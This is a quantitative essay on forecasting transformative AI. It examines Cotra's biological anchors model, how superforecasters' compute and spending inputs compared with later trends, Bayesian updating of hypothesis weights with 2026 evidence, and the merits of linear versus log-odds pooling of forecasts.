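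Some of the disagreement arose because forecasters in the tournament predicted the retail price of a chip, while Cotra considered what large companies pay after discounts, which she put at two to three times less. Her revised figure for 2022 also allowed for a newer chip that was two to three times better value and for developers using about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Together, the discount, the newer chip and the higher usage raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar almost tenfold. In the worked example, that would bring the forecast forward by a little over two years while growth is at full speed.

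The spending forecasts differed more in method. Many superforecasters took the cost of current projects and applied a modest multiplier, while Cotra worked backwards from what a company could afford if the payoff were large enough. One team noted that training costs seemed to have stayed around $10 million for several years, and another mentioned cost-cutting at large technology companies. On prices, a team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data and that many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article. As a result, most of their predicted prices for future years were worse than those manufacturers had already achieved.

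According to Hadshar, Epoch AI's estimates showed that by 2023 a training run had cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024, and the price of computation was outside their 90 per cent range. Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run in 2025 still looked far too high in 2023, and she had lowered her estimate of its likelihood the year before.

The forecast growth rates were even further off. The superforecasters' spending and price forecasts together imply that the largest affordable training run grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Astral Codex Ten gives Epoch AI's figure for actual growth as 3.6, including the effect of longer training runs. The superforecasters' forecast for algorithms implied improvement by a factor of 1.5 a year, which is closer than Cotra's to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.0 but still much too low. Their inputs imply that no developer could afford a run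 of 1e26 FLOP until about 2030, while Epoch AI projects around ten models above that level by 2026.

The superforecasters' rates were averages up to 2050, so a long slump in investment could still bring growth down towards those rates. But the 20 per cent for 2050 is poor evidence against Cotra's 46 per cent, because it depends most on the input that the superforecasters got furthest wrong. Experts might not have helped much. Their inputs tended to be closer to Cotra's but gave similar results in the model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025.

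The effect of the inputs depends on the weights. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' inputs are compatible with very short timelines for anyone who expects a low compute requirement. With those inputs and the stand-in distributions, putting all the weight on the lifetime anchor gives a 36 per cent probability of transformative AI by 2030 and 77 per cent by 2050.

### Are single values for the other inputs good enough?

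Cotra gave the compute requirement a distribution spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, but used a single number for each halving time, doubling time and ceiling. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett objected that the final distribution of dates is too narrow because the calculation leaves out uncertainty about those numbers. Before 2020, he had thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and he did not think the report gave much reason to narrow that range. Hobbhahn likewise called the model overconfident because it treats price and algorithmic trends as fixed values.

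Barnett also thought Cotra's hardware forecast was too optimistic, because prices had recently been halving only about every three and a half years. He gave an 80 per cent chance that her hardware milestones would be reached later than she forecast. Cotra has done better on this point so far. According to Astral Codex Ten, her forecast of FLOP per dollar was close to what happened.

A reader replied to Barnett that extra uncertainty should make people *more* confident of TAI by 2030, because it adds probability to the early end of the distribution as well as the late end. How much it adds depends on how uncertain the inputs are.

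Averaging P(t) over several possible values of affordable computation accounts for uncertainty about the inputs. Suppose the worked example's figure for 2030 is equally likely to be 1 OOM too high or too low, and its figures for 2050 and 2100 could be off by 3 OOM either way.

| Year | Single value | Equal chances of higher and lower |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 7% | 7% |
| 2050 | 53% | 51% |
| 2100 | 82% | 76% |

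The change is small because the requirement is already so uncertain. Its standard deviation across the six stand-in distributions is about 4 OOM. Variances of independent uncertainties add, so including another uncertainty with a standard deviation of 2 OOM raises the total standard deviation only to about 4.6 OOM.

Symmetrical errors of this size were not what happened, though. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's inputs implied that effective computation, which counts better algorithms as extra FLOP, would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and it has actually grown by a factor of 10.7. Over ten years that difference compounds to almost 5 OOM. If a forecaster had given a one in five chance to having 5 OOM more in 2030 than the worked example assumes, and four in five to the original figure, the probability for that year would have been

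0.8 × 7.2 + 0.2 × 39.2 = 13.6 per cent,

nearly twice the original 7.2. Barnett's objection therefore matters most for the near term, and only if the forecaster takes large errors seriously. Moderate error bars around Cotra's numbers would have changed little.

Uncertainty about how fast available compute will grow also differs from uncertainty about the hypotheses, because faster growth in spending or better hardware makes the compute required under every hypothesis available sooner. A forecaster who leaves this uncertainty out can't compensate by adjusting the weights without also changing the probabilities assigned to different compute requirements.

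## How should the weights change when evidence arrives?

Applied to the seven items on Cotra's list, Bayes' theorem gives

new pᵢ = pᵢ × Lᵢ / (p₁ × L₁ + … + p₇ × L₇).

Here Lᵢ is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observation under hypothesis i, and the seventh item is "none of the above". Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so an observation that is equally improbable under every hypothesis doesn't change the weights. This is why *Bayes' Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing* recommends comparing a hypothesis with its strongest rivals instead of testing it alone. The post also notes that people filling in a table of evidence can mistakenly write down how probable the hypothesis seems given the evidence, instead of the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis.

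### Inside a hypothesis and between hypotheses

Each anchor hypothesis is a probability distribution over amounts of computation, so evidence can change both its shape and its weight. Let L(x) be the probability of the observation if the requirement is x FLOP. Within each hypothesis, the forecaster multiplies the probability of each amount by L(x) and adds up the products to get the hypothesis's likelihood, Lᵢ. The forecaster then divides each product by Lᵢ to get the new distribution, and multiplies the hypothesis's old weight by Lᵢ to get its new weight before normalisation.

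Suppose a hypothesis has a weight of 20 per cent and puts a quarter of its probability on amounts of compute that turn out to be too small. Rescaling its distribution spreads that quarter over the larger amounts, and its weight should fall to 15 per cent before normalisation. A forecaster who only rescales the distribution wrongly leaves the weight unchanged, even though a quarter of the hypothesis's prediction has failed. The forecaster can avoid this mistake by applying L(x) to the whole mixture at once and rescaling at the end, which gives the same answer as updating the distributions and the weights separately.

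### Cotra's cut against cheap training runs

Cotra made this kind of update in her 2020 report because no company had yet built a transformative model. She set L(x) to about zero below 1e23 FLOP and to one above 1e27, rising linearly in OOM between them. So 1e24 FLOP keeps a quarter of its probability, 1e25 keeps half and 1e26 keeps three quarters. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, so a run of 1e27 FLOP would have cost about $10 billion at the same price per FLOP. Nobody had spent that much, so the lack of a transformative model was not evidence against requirements that high.

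The cut removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's distribution, 10 per cent of the short-horizon anchor's, and less than 5 per cent of each of the other four. In the table, the weights start equal, "none of the above" is left out, and the losses under 5 per cent are treated as zero.

| | Lifetime anchor | Short horizon | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
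| Share that survives | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Weight after | 12.5% | 16.1% | 17.9% |

Cotra did not do this calculation for her own weights, but accounted for the losses by judgement. When she explained her 5 per cent weight on the lifetime anchor, she described the argument as an update of almost a factor of 2 against it. That would need a loss of about half, whereas a 30 per cent loss is only a factor of 1.4. She may have been including broader objections from the same section of her report. Those objections were that the lifetime anchor implied that markets had badly underpriced AI companies, and that economic growth could jump from about 3 to 30 per cent a year without passing through intermediate rates. The discrepancy is small in absolute terms, since to end at 5 per cent she would have had to start at about 7 per cent with the smaller factor and between 9 and 10 per cent with the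 larger.

It matters more to someone who applies their own equal weights to her truncated distributions. If those weights represent their view before considering that TAI has not yet been developed, they have updated the distribution within each hypothesis but not the weights on the hypotheses.

### What changed in 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15 to 35 per cent and moved her median from 2050 to 2040. She also gave TAI a 15 per cent chance by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2050. Her odds for 2036 rose from 15:85 to 35:65, a factor of about 3. This implies that she judged what she had seen and worked out since 2020 to be about three times as likely if TAI was coming by 2036 as if it wasn't.

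Much of that was rethinking. The change Cotra ranked highest was a lower bar for TAI. In 2020 she imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She now thought it would be enough to automate most machine-learning research and engineering, because the speed-up would soon produce AI that could do the rest. Lowering the bar changes the quantity the hypotheses are about, so it isn't a Bayesian update. The forecaster first has to redraw the distribution inside each hypothesis, in this case for a smaller model and shorter horizons.

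The lower bar also led Cotra to move weight towards short horizons. She had expected long ones mainly because she thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills efficiently. By 2022 she had seen little sign that developers could train this ability without a lot of compute, but she no longer thought the first transformative models would need it. She also gave significant weight to her "GPT-N" hypothesis, under which training takes about as much compute as scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain. Its horizon is about one subjective second, compared with a typical 32 for the short-horizon hypothesis. Compute is proportional to the horizon, so GPT-N's median is about 3e29 FLOP, down from 1e31 for the short-horizon hypothesis.

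Observations played a smaller part. Deep learning had kept improving with scale between 2020 and 2022, when it could have stalled, and this modestly raised her confidence in the 80 per cent she had given to the long-horizon hypothesis or one requiring less compute. Progress on some benchmarks had also exceeded forecasters' predictions. Her correction to the price of computation and her expectation that profitable AI would attract more research money changed other inputs but not the weights.

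Research on a model called Chinchilla, by contrast, suggested a higher compute requirement. It indicated that developers should train a model of a given size on more data than Cotra had assumed, and because she fixes the size by comparison with the brain, more data meant more compute. A reader objected that discovering a better way to train can't increase the compute TAI needs, because the old way still works. Both views can be right, depending on what the forecaster holds fixed. The finding raises the requirement if the forecaster thinks a brain-sized model has to be trained in the best available way, and lowers it if they have a particular level of performance in mind.

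Readers also questioned the shape of the new forecast. Cotra gave 10 per cent by about 2026 and 50 per cent by 2040. Her probability rose by 1.25 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2030, by more than 3 points a year until 2040, and by 1 point a year after that. She defended the slowdown after 2040 by saying that spending could not keep growing so fast, but the slow rise before 2030 is harder to justify. She also suspected that she was updating too slowly, because a large revision would make her earlier views look unreasonable. However, most of her social circle expected TAI soon, which could have pushed her to update too far.

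If the absence of TAI were the only new evidence, updating the 2022 figures would mean removing the 10 per cent assigned to dates up to 2026 and rescaling the rest. This would cut the probability of TAI by 2030 from 15 to below 6 per cent and move the median to about 2045. Cotra's views have instead shifted towards earlier dates.

### Cotra's view in 2026

Cotra now works at METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long a human expert would need. In January 2026 she forecast that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. A month later METR estimated about 12 hours for the new Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she called her January forecast much too conservative and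 raised it to more than 100 hours.

She kept her probability that AI research and development would be *fully* automated by the end of 2026 at 10 per cent, and thought it much more likely within three to five years. She doubted that models had the research judgement and creativity needed, but for the first time she saw no solid trend that ruled it out. Full automation is a stricter standard than the one she used in 2022, which required automating only most of the work. In January she had given more demanding milestones even lower probabilities for 2026, at 5 per cent for AI that outperforms top human experts and 2.5 per cent for AI that could sustain itself without people.

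Her reasoning in this post is about task lengths and what models still do badly. The six hypotheses don't come into it.

### The same cut with 2026 computation

In 2020 the case against a requirement of 1e25 FLOP was indirect, because nobody had tried a training run that large. Developers have since far exceeded it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or by a factor of about 10,000. The largest run Epoch AI lists is that of Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP. Growth at the same rate for another 17 months would bring the largest run to about 5e27 FLOP by December 2026.

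The hardware points to a similar figure. The largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, each of which can perform about 1e15 FLOP per second. Running all of it for 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed would provide

1.5e6 × 1e15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 8.6e6 seconds ≈ 5e27 FLOP.

Developers don't always do the largest training run they can afford. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model.

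Cotra's hypotheses assume the algorithms of 2020, so the 5e27 has to be multiplied by a factor for six years of algorithmic progress. Estimates of that factor vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, cites three sources that put it at roughly 3 to 4 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the same month, gave a best guess of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, after allowing for the later stages of training. Over six years, a factor of 3 a year compounds to about 730 and a factor of 10 to a million.

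The table applies a cut of the same shape as Cotra's to the stand-in distributions used for the yearly forecast. The cut leaves the probability of compute amounts above today's affordable level untouched, rules out amounts more than 4 orders of magnitude below it, and reduces the probability linearly in between. This gradual reduction also allows for delay, since a model trained last month could be transformative but not yet have had its effects.

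| | Factor of 2 a year | Factor of 3 a year | Factor of 10 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable run, in 2020 terms | 3e29 FLOP | 4e30 FLOP | 5e33 FLOP |
| Removed from lifetime anchor | 44% | 57% | 92% |
| Removed from short horizon | 10% | 20% | 59% |
| Removed from genome anchor | 0% | 2% | 28% |
| Removed from medium horizon | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Removed from long horizon and evolution anchor | 0% | 0% | 0% |

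With a factor of 3, Cotra's probability for the lifetime anchor falls from 5 to 2 per cent, the short horizon falls from 20 to 17 per cent, and the medium horizon rises from 30 to 32 per cent. With a factor of 10, they become 0.5, 11 and 33 per cent instead.

At the slower rate of algorithmic progress, the absence of TAI is weak evidence, because the mixture with her 2020 weights gave it a 93 per cent probability. The median requirement rises by only half an OOM, which five months of growth in training runs and algorithms would offset. At the faster rate, the mixture gave it a 76 per cent probability and the median rises by 1.7 OOM, but the affordable amount of compute then grows fiftyfold a year, which offsets the rise within a year. Faster algorithmic progress therefore rules out more of the low-compute hypotheses and also brings the high-compute ones within reach sooner.

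The conversion at the faster rate is open to doubt because it implies that a 2026 developer gets a million times as much out of each FLOP as a 2020 developer did. Epoch AI finds a gain of that size hard to square with how similar the models look, and suspects that much of it comes from better data. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a still higher estimate, a factor of 16 to 60 a year. But it measures the decline in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model may already have, and no model has reached TAI.

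Scale also complicates the conversion. An earlier estimate put the efficiency gain from better algorithms at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for less than a hundredfold at small scales. They traced much of the gap to improvements that save more compute as training runs get larger. Most of the gain they identified came from the Chinchilla rebalancing of data and model size and from the replacement of older networks with transformers, the design behind today's language models. Transformers were already in use in 2020, so the gain from adopting them can't count towards the conversion.

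Cotra caps algorithmic progress at 2 orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, which would also make the cut smaller. With that cap, algorithmic progress of 3x a year and 10x a year both remove 46 per cent of the lifetime anchor and 11 per cent of the short-horizon distribution. A reader who thinks recent benchmark gains would carry over fully to TAI would have to drop the cap and accept the larger cut.

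### Capable models as evidence for the cheap hypotheses

Models have also become far more capable than many people expected at these levels of compute. Of the 19 tasks in METR's collection that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. This is more surprising if models must train on long tasks to learn to plan and work over long stretches, as the long-horizon hypothesis assumes, than if skills learned over short horizons carry over to longer ones.

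"Less surprising" is hard to quantify because the hypotheses were never meant to predict capabilities like these. Cotra's framework compared the models of 2020 to bees and mice, and she later admitted that she didn't know how well a mouse would write code if bred for it. The likelihoods below are therefore only illustrative. They give such capabilities a 60 per cent chance of appearing by now under the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, 30 per cent under the genome and medium-horizon ones, and 10 per cent under the rest.

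| Hypothesis | Cotra's weight, 2020 | After the cut (factor of 3 a year) | After capabilities as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 17% | 37% |
| Genome anchor | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 16% | 6% |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | 11% | 4% |
| None of the above | 10% | 11% | 4% |

The combined probability of the two hypotheses that require the least compute falls from 25 per cent to 20, then rises to 41. Much weaker capability evidence would be enough to offset the initial fall. To regain its position relative to the long-horizon hypothesis, the short-horizon hypothesis needs evidence that is only 1.25 times as likely under it as under the long-horizon one. The lifetime anchor needs a ratio of 2.3. If algorithms improve by a factor of 10 a year, the required ratios are 2.4 for the short horizon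 and 12 for the lifetime anchor, which would therefore need very strong support.

Some capabilities are better evidence than others. In 2022 Cotra said she would have been impressed by a model that trained on many video games and then learned to play an unfamiliar one decently within a few hours, or by one that performed well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime. Even GPT-3 was trained on about 100 times that many. A model that can do a week's programming after training on vastly more text than any programmer has read is good evidence that short-horizon training can achieve a lot, but it is not evidence that machines learn as efficiently as children.

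That distinction is less important because Cotra assigns her weights to amounts of computation, not to ways of learning. One participant in a later discussion of her forecast wanted to give the lifetime anchor more weight and make the original downward adjustment to it smaller.

### What counts as TAI

All these calculations assume that TAI has not arrived, which is plainly true on the economic-growth definition Cotra gave Filan. Current models also fall short of some lower standards. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. It reported in *Our latest work* that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

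Cotra's 2022 bar, which requires AI that speeds up AI research many times over, is closer, and there are signs of some speed-up. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. That is a large increase, but it covers one kind of output at one company and is still some way short of speeding up the whole field many times over.

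A forecaster with a looser definition, such as AI that does a large amount of valuable work, might decide that AI has already crossed the threshold. The update then reverses, because the evidence rules out every requirement above the compute developers have used. With the stand-in distributions, Cotra's weights and an affordable run of 4e30 FLOP in 2020 terms, the lifetime anchor rises to 28 per cent and the short horizon to 61 per cent. The medium horizon falls to 2 per cent, and the long-horizon and evolution hypotheses fall to zero.

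The definition of transformative AI also has to stay the same from the update to the forecast. If someone lowers the weights on the low-compute hypotheses because the economy isn't growing ten times faster, they shouldn't use the new weights to predict when AI will automate AI research. Speeding up growth that much is harder than automating AI research, so those hypotheses will get too little weight and the predicted date will be too late.

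## When is a weighted average the right way to combine, and what are the other rules?

Cotra's forecast is a weighted average of the probabilities that her hypotheses imply. Statisticians call this *linear pooling*, one of several fixed rules for combining many probabilities into one. People who combine forecasts from different sources often prefer another rule. Much of their disagreement about which rule is best disappears once they specify where the probabilities came from.

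### The formulas

Suppose n sources give an event the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and their weights w₁ to wₙ add up to one. The linear pool is

p = w₁ × p₁ + … + wₙ × pₙ.

The *geometric mean of odds* first turns each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p), and then multiplies the odds together, each raised to the power of its weight:

o = o₁^w₁ × … × oₙ^wₙ.

Taking the geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to averaging their logarithms, so people also call it averaging log odds. With equal weights, forecasts of 10 and 50 per cent have odds of 1/9 and 1. The geometric mean of these odds is 1/3, or a probability of 25 per cent, while the linear pool gives 30 per cent.

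*Logarithmic pooling* does the same for a whole distribution. If f₁(x) is the probability density that the first source gives to the amount x, the pool is

f(x) = f₁(x)^w₁ × … × fₙ(x)^wₙ / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the total probability one. When there are only two possible outcomes, this gives the same answer as the geometric mean of odds. Under either rule, a source that gives an outcome zero probability vetoes it, however little weight the source has.

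### One forecaster with two hypotheses

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two hypotheses about the compute requirement. Each is a normal distribution in OOM with a standard deviation of 2. One is centred on 1e28 FLOP and the other on 1e36.

The linear pool keeps both peaks. The logarithmic pool gives another normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 and a single peak at 1e32. If x is the exponent, the logarithms of the two densities are, apart from constants, −(x − 28)²/8 and −(x − 36)²/8, and their average is −(x − 32)²/8.

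| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1e28 FLOP is enough | 25% | 2% |
| 1e30 FLOP is enough | 42% | 16% |
| 1e32 FLOP is enough | 50% | 50% |
| 1e34 FLOP is enough | 58% | 84% |
| 1e36 FLOP is enough | 75% | 98% |
| Requirement is between 1e31 and 1e33 | 6% | 38% |

The medians are the same, but the logarithmic pool's most likely amount, 1e32 FLOP, is improbable under both hypotheses because it is two standard deviations from either centre. The logarithmic pool also contradicts the forecaster's beliefs. They think the first hypothesis has a 50 per cent chance of being right and that, if it is, 1e28 FLOP has a 50 per cent chance of being enough. These beliefs imply a probability of at least 25 per cent that 1e28 FLOP is enough, but the logarithmic pool gives 2 per cent.

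A single forecaster with mutually exclusive hypotheses must combine them with the linear pool, which is a weighted average. The weights are the forecaster's probabilities for the hypotheses, so the average follows from the law of total probability, and any other rule gives an answer that conflicts with its inputs. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) calls the linear rule "highly democratic" because every distribution keeps its influence. The result often has several peaks, as the forecaster should expect when the hypotheses are rivals.

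### Sources that each bring evidence

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each rule gives exactly the right answer and checks the results by simulation. Averaging is exact when the sources describe alternative circumstances. The paper's example is a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30 per cent chance of being true on one reading and 80 per cent on the other, and the readings are equally likely, its probability is 55 per cent. Cotra's hypotheses are like these readings because only one of them applies.

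The situation changes when two sources judge the same case from separate evidence. Suppose one AI model looks at a picture and another reads the accompanying text, both start from 50 per cent, and both arrive at 80. If the picture and the text are independent given the truth, the combined probability is 94 per cent, because each source has evidence that the other lacked. The rule is to multiply the odds, then divide by the shared starting odds, o₀, so that they count only once:

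o = o₁ × o₂ / o₀.

The experts' starting probabilities can greatly affect the right combined forecast. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of two experts with independent evidence who both say 25 per cent. The right combined probability is 10 per cent if they both started from 50 per cent, but 50 per cent if they both started from 10 per cent. The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds would both return 25 per cent in either case. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) proposes a formula for people who don't know the starting probabilities. It adds up log odds and has one adjustable parameter.

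The geometric mean of odds is exactly right in a narrower set of cases. Tammet and colleagues describe one in which two sources have independent evidence and both exaggerate, each reporting odds of 16 to 1 when its evidence supports only 4 to 1. The correct combined odds are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which is also the geometric mean of the two reports.

No rule that uses only the reported probabilities can be right every time. Suppose someone deals a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the first two look at their own cards. Each says that the third player has a 50 per cent chance of holding the king. Their answers show that neither of them has it, so the third player must.

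The two normal distributions in the earlier example could also have come from two laboratories that independently measured the compute requirement, each with a typical error of 2 OOM. It would then make sense to multiply the distributions, which would give a single peak at 1e32 with a standard deviation of 1.4 OOM. But measurements 8 OOM apart would also suggest that one laboratory had made a mistake. Cotra's anchors aren't measurements of this sort, so the lifetime anchor doesn't give a forecaster who believes the evolution anchor any reason to move towards the middle.

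### Updating and merging

Statisticians have also compared the rules by the properties they preserve. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveyed and classified the methods then available. Two properties often come up when forecasters disagree.

One property is consistency under updating, or *external Bayesianity*, which means that pooling and then updating gives the same result as updating and then pooling. Suppose two experts with equal weights assign an event probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. Both then see evidence that is four times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't, so their probabilities rise to 94 and 50 per cent. The linear pool of the updated probabilities is 72 per cent, but the linear pool of the original probabilities is 50 per cent, which updates to 80. The geometric mean of odds gives 80 per cent in either order.

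The linear pool also gives 80 per cent whether the forecasts are averaged before or after updating, provided the weights change with the evidence. Suppose the evidence had a probability of 0.8 if the event was coming and 0.2 if it wasn't. Under the first expert's forecast, the probability of the evidence was 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and under the second expert's it was 0.32. With these as the new weights, the average of 94 and 50 per cent is 80. Bayes' theorem updates the weights on Cotra's hypotheses in the same way, so the linear pool is inconsistent only if the weights aren't updated for how well each source predicted the evidence.

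The other property, which statisticians call *marginalisation*, is that merging outcomes before or after combining the experts' probabilities gives the same result. *Average probabilities, not log odds* illustrates it with three experts and three events, exactly one of which will happen.

| | Event A | Event B | Event C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
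| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Linear pool | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 97.5% |

One reader replied that people can rescale the last row to 100 per cent. The post's author answered that the probability of A would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about B and C.

The same thing happens with the compute requirement. In the two-hypothesis example, logarithmic pooling of the densities puts 38 per cent of the probability between 1e31 and 1e33. A forecaster could instead treat "Is 1e31 enough?" and "Is 1e33 enough?" as separate questions and take the geometric mean of the odds for each. Subtracting the first pooled probability from the second gives 54 per cent for the same range. The linear pool gives 6 per cent with either method.

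A rule with fixed weights can't have both properties unless it puts all the weight on one source, so someone choosing a rule has to decide which property to give up. Tammet and colleagues cite theorems showing that, under certain conditions, weighted averages are the only rules that compute an event's pooled probability solely from the probabilities the sources gave that event, and that agree with the sources when they are unanimous. Genest found that any pooling rule satisfying two intuitively appealing axioms ignores all opinions but one.

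### The dispute over other people's forecasts

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds recommend it as the default for combining different people's forecasts. One reason they give is that a group that pools this way behaves from the outside like a single Bayesian, a property called external Bayesianity. Another is that averaging probabilities wastes what a confident expert knows. If an outsider says 10 per cent and an insider says 0.1 per cent, the average is about 5 per cent, and it is still about 5 per cent if the insider says 0.01 per cent instead. The geometric mean of odds, expressed as a probability, falls from 1.04 to 0.33 per cent with the same change.

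*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that an extreme probability need not come from strong evidence. Suppose two experts predict the next 20 flips of a coin. The first gives every possible sequence the same probability, about one in a million. The second gives one particular sequence a probability of 10 per cent, which is less extreme but would take remarkable evidence to justify. The post also points out that a single unreliable source can move an average of log odds by any amount, whereas its effect on an average of probabilities is limited.

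That limit protects against only one kind of error, as a reader showed with a lottery example. If nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, the average is about one in a hundred, which makes tickets look worth buying. Another reader answered with a case where the ten numbers are the same but the tenth person is right. Ten people are asked how likely they are to catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine might work out the odds of a random match, while the tenth looks the sequence up and finds it in every variant of the Covid virus.

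A third reader simulated experts who all follow the same evidence as it arrives but stop watching at different times. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts. In this simulation, averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities. Many forecasting communities seem similar, with members who follow the same news with varying care.

The two sides agree about rival models, however. Supporters of the geometric mean still recommend averaging probabilities when models make mutually exclusive assumptions. One of their examples is forecasts of transformative AI that assume different routes to it. The strongest argument in the LessWrong post also starts from the premise that if one of several models is roughly right and nobody knows which, the average is the correct answer. The dispute therefore affects how someone should combine Cotra's forecast with other people's,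 but not how she combines her own hypotheses.

### What the scores show

The *Brier score* and the *log score* are two common measures of forecast accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The log score used here is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. The table gives scores for 899 resolved yes-or-no questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, with more weight on recent predictions.

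| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Mean of probabilities, extremised | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised | 0.111 | 0.350 |

*Extremising* means pushing the pooled forecast away from 50 per cent by multiplying its log odds by a factor greater than one. The usual reason is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence, so the group as a whole has grounds to be more confident than its average member. The factors used in the last two rows, 1.60 and 1.55, are the ones that worked best on these questions, so the improvement is partly due to hindsight.

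The geometric mean of odds outperforms the mean of probabilities, but extremising both removes most of the difference. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from making an underconfident crowd's forecasts more extreme. Metaculus users were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so the best extremising factor for old questions may be too large for new ones. The choice of rule mattered less than the weights. Without the extra weight on recent predictions, the geometric mean of odds has a Brier score of 0.130, which is worse than that of the weighted mean of probabilities.

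More recent evidence comes from *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which studied 70 language-model forecasters from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. The researchers sorted the forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, each of which had answered the same questions. They then combined pairs of weaker forecasters and counted how many of the 1,121 pairs did at least as well as the best single forecaster in their group.

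| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the best forecaster | Pairs that beat or matched both of their own members |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 6% | 66% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5% | 61% |
| Linear pool with learned weights | 28% | 96% |
| Log-odds pool with learned weights | 7% | 91% |

With equal weights, the two rules performed similarly. Combining helped far more with weights learned on a random half of the questions and tested on the other half, especially for the linear pool. The learned weights didn't have to add up to one, so the rule could also scale a pair's forecasts up or down. But Peng and colleagues found that correcting each forecaster separately could not generally explain the gain. Adding more forecasters did little. With the learned linear rule, at least one pair succeeded in 11 of the 16 groups, compared with 12 groups for sets of three and 11 for sets of four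 or five.

These tests all used questions that had already resolved, and every group in the language-model test shared more than a thousand of them. Nobody has a record like that for the date of transformative AI, so a forecaster can't learn the weights this way.

Extremising corrects for evidence that is spread across several people. Cotra is one person, and her weights should already reflect everything she knows, so none of this is a reason to extremise a mixture of hypotheses like hers.

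### Bayesian model averaging and stacking

Statisticians have the same problem when several models could explain their data. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, warned that analysts who pick one model and proceed as if it had generated the data become overconfident. Their remedy, *Bayesian model averaging*, keeps all the models and weights each by its probability given the data. For a quantity Δ, data y and models M₁ to M_K,

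p(Δ | y) = p(Δ | M₁, y) × p(M₁ | y) + … + p(Δ | M_K, y) × p(M_K | y).

This is a linear pool whose weights come from Bayes' theorem. Cotra's method has the same structure, but its weights come almost entirely from judgement rather than data.

The weights depend on how widely each model spreads its predictions. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the example of a parameter that is almost certainly between −1 and 1. An analyst could as easily describe their initial uncertainty with a standard deviation of 100 as with 10, since both distributions are practically flat over that range, but using 100 divides the model's probability by about ten. Similarly, widening one of Cotra's distributions to be cautious makes amounts of compute near its centre less probable and distant amounts more probable. If evidence then points to an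 amount near the centre, the hypothesis will get less weight than it would have with the narrower distribution.

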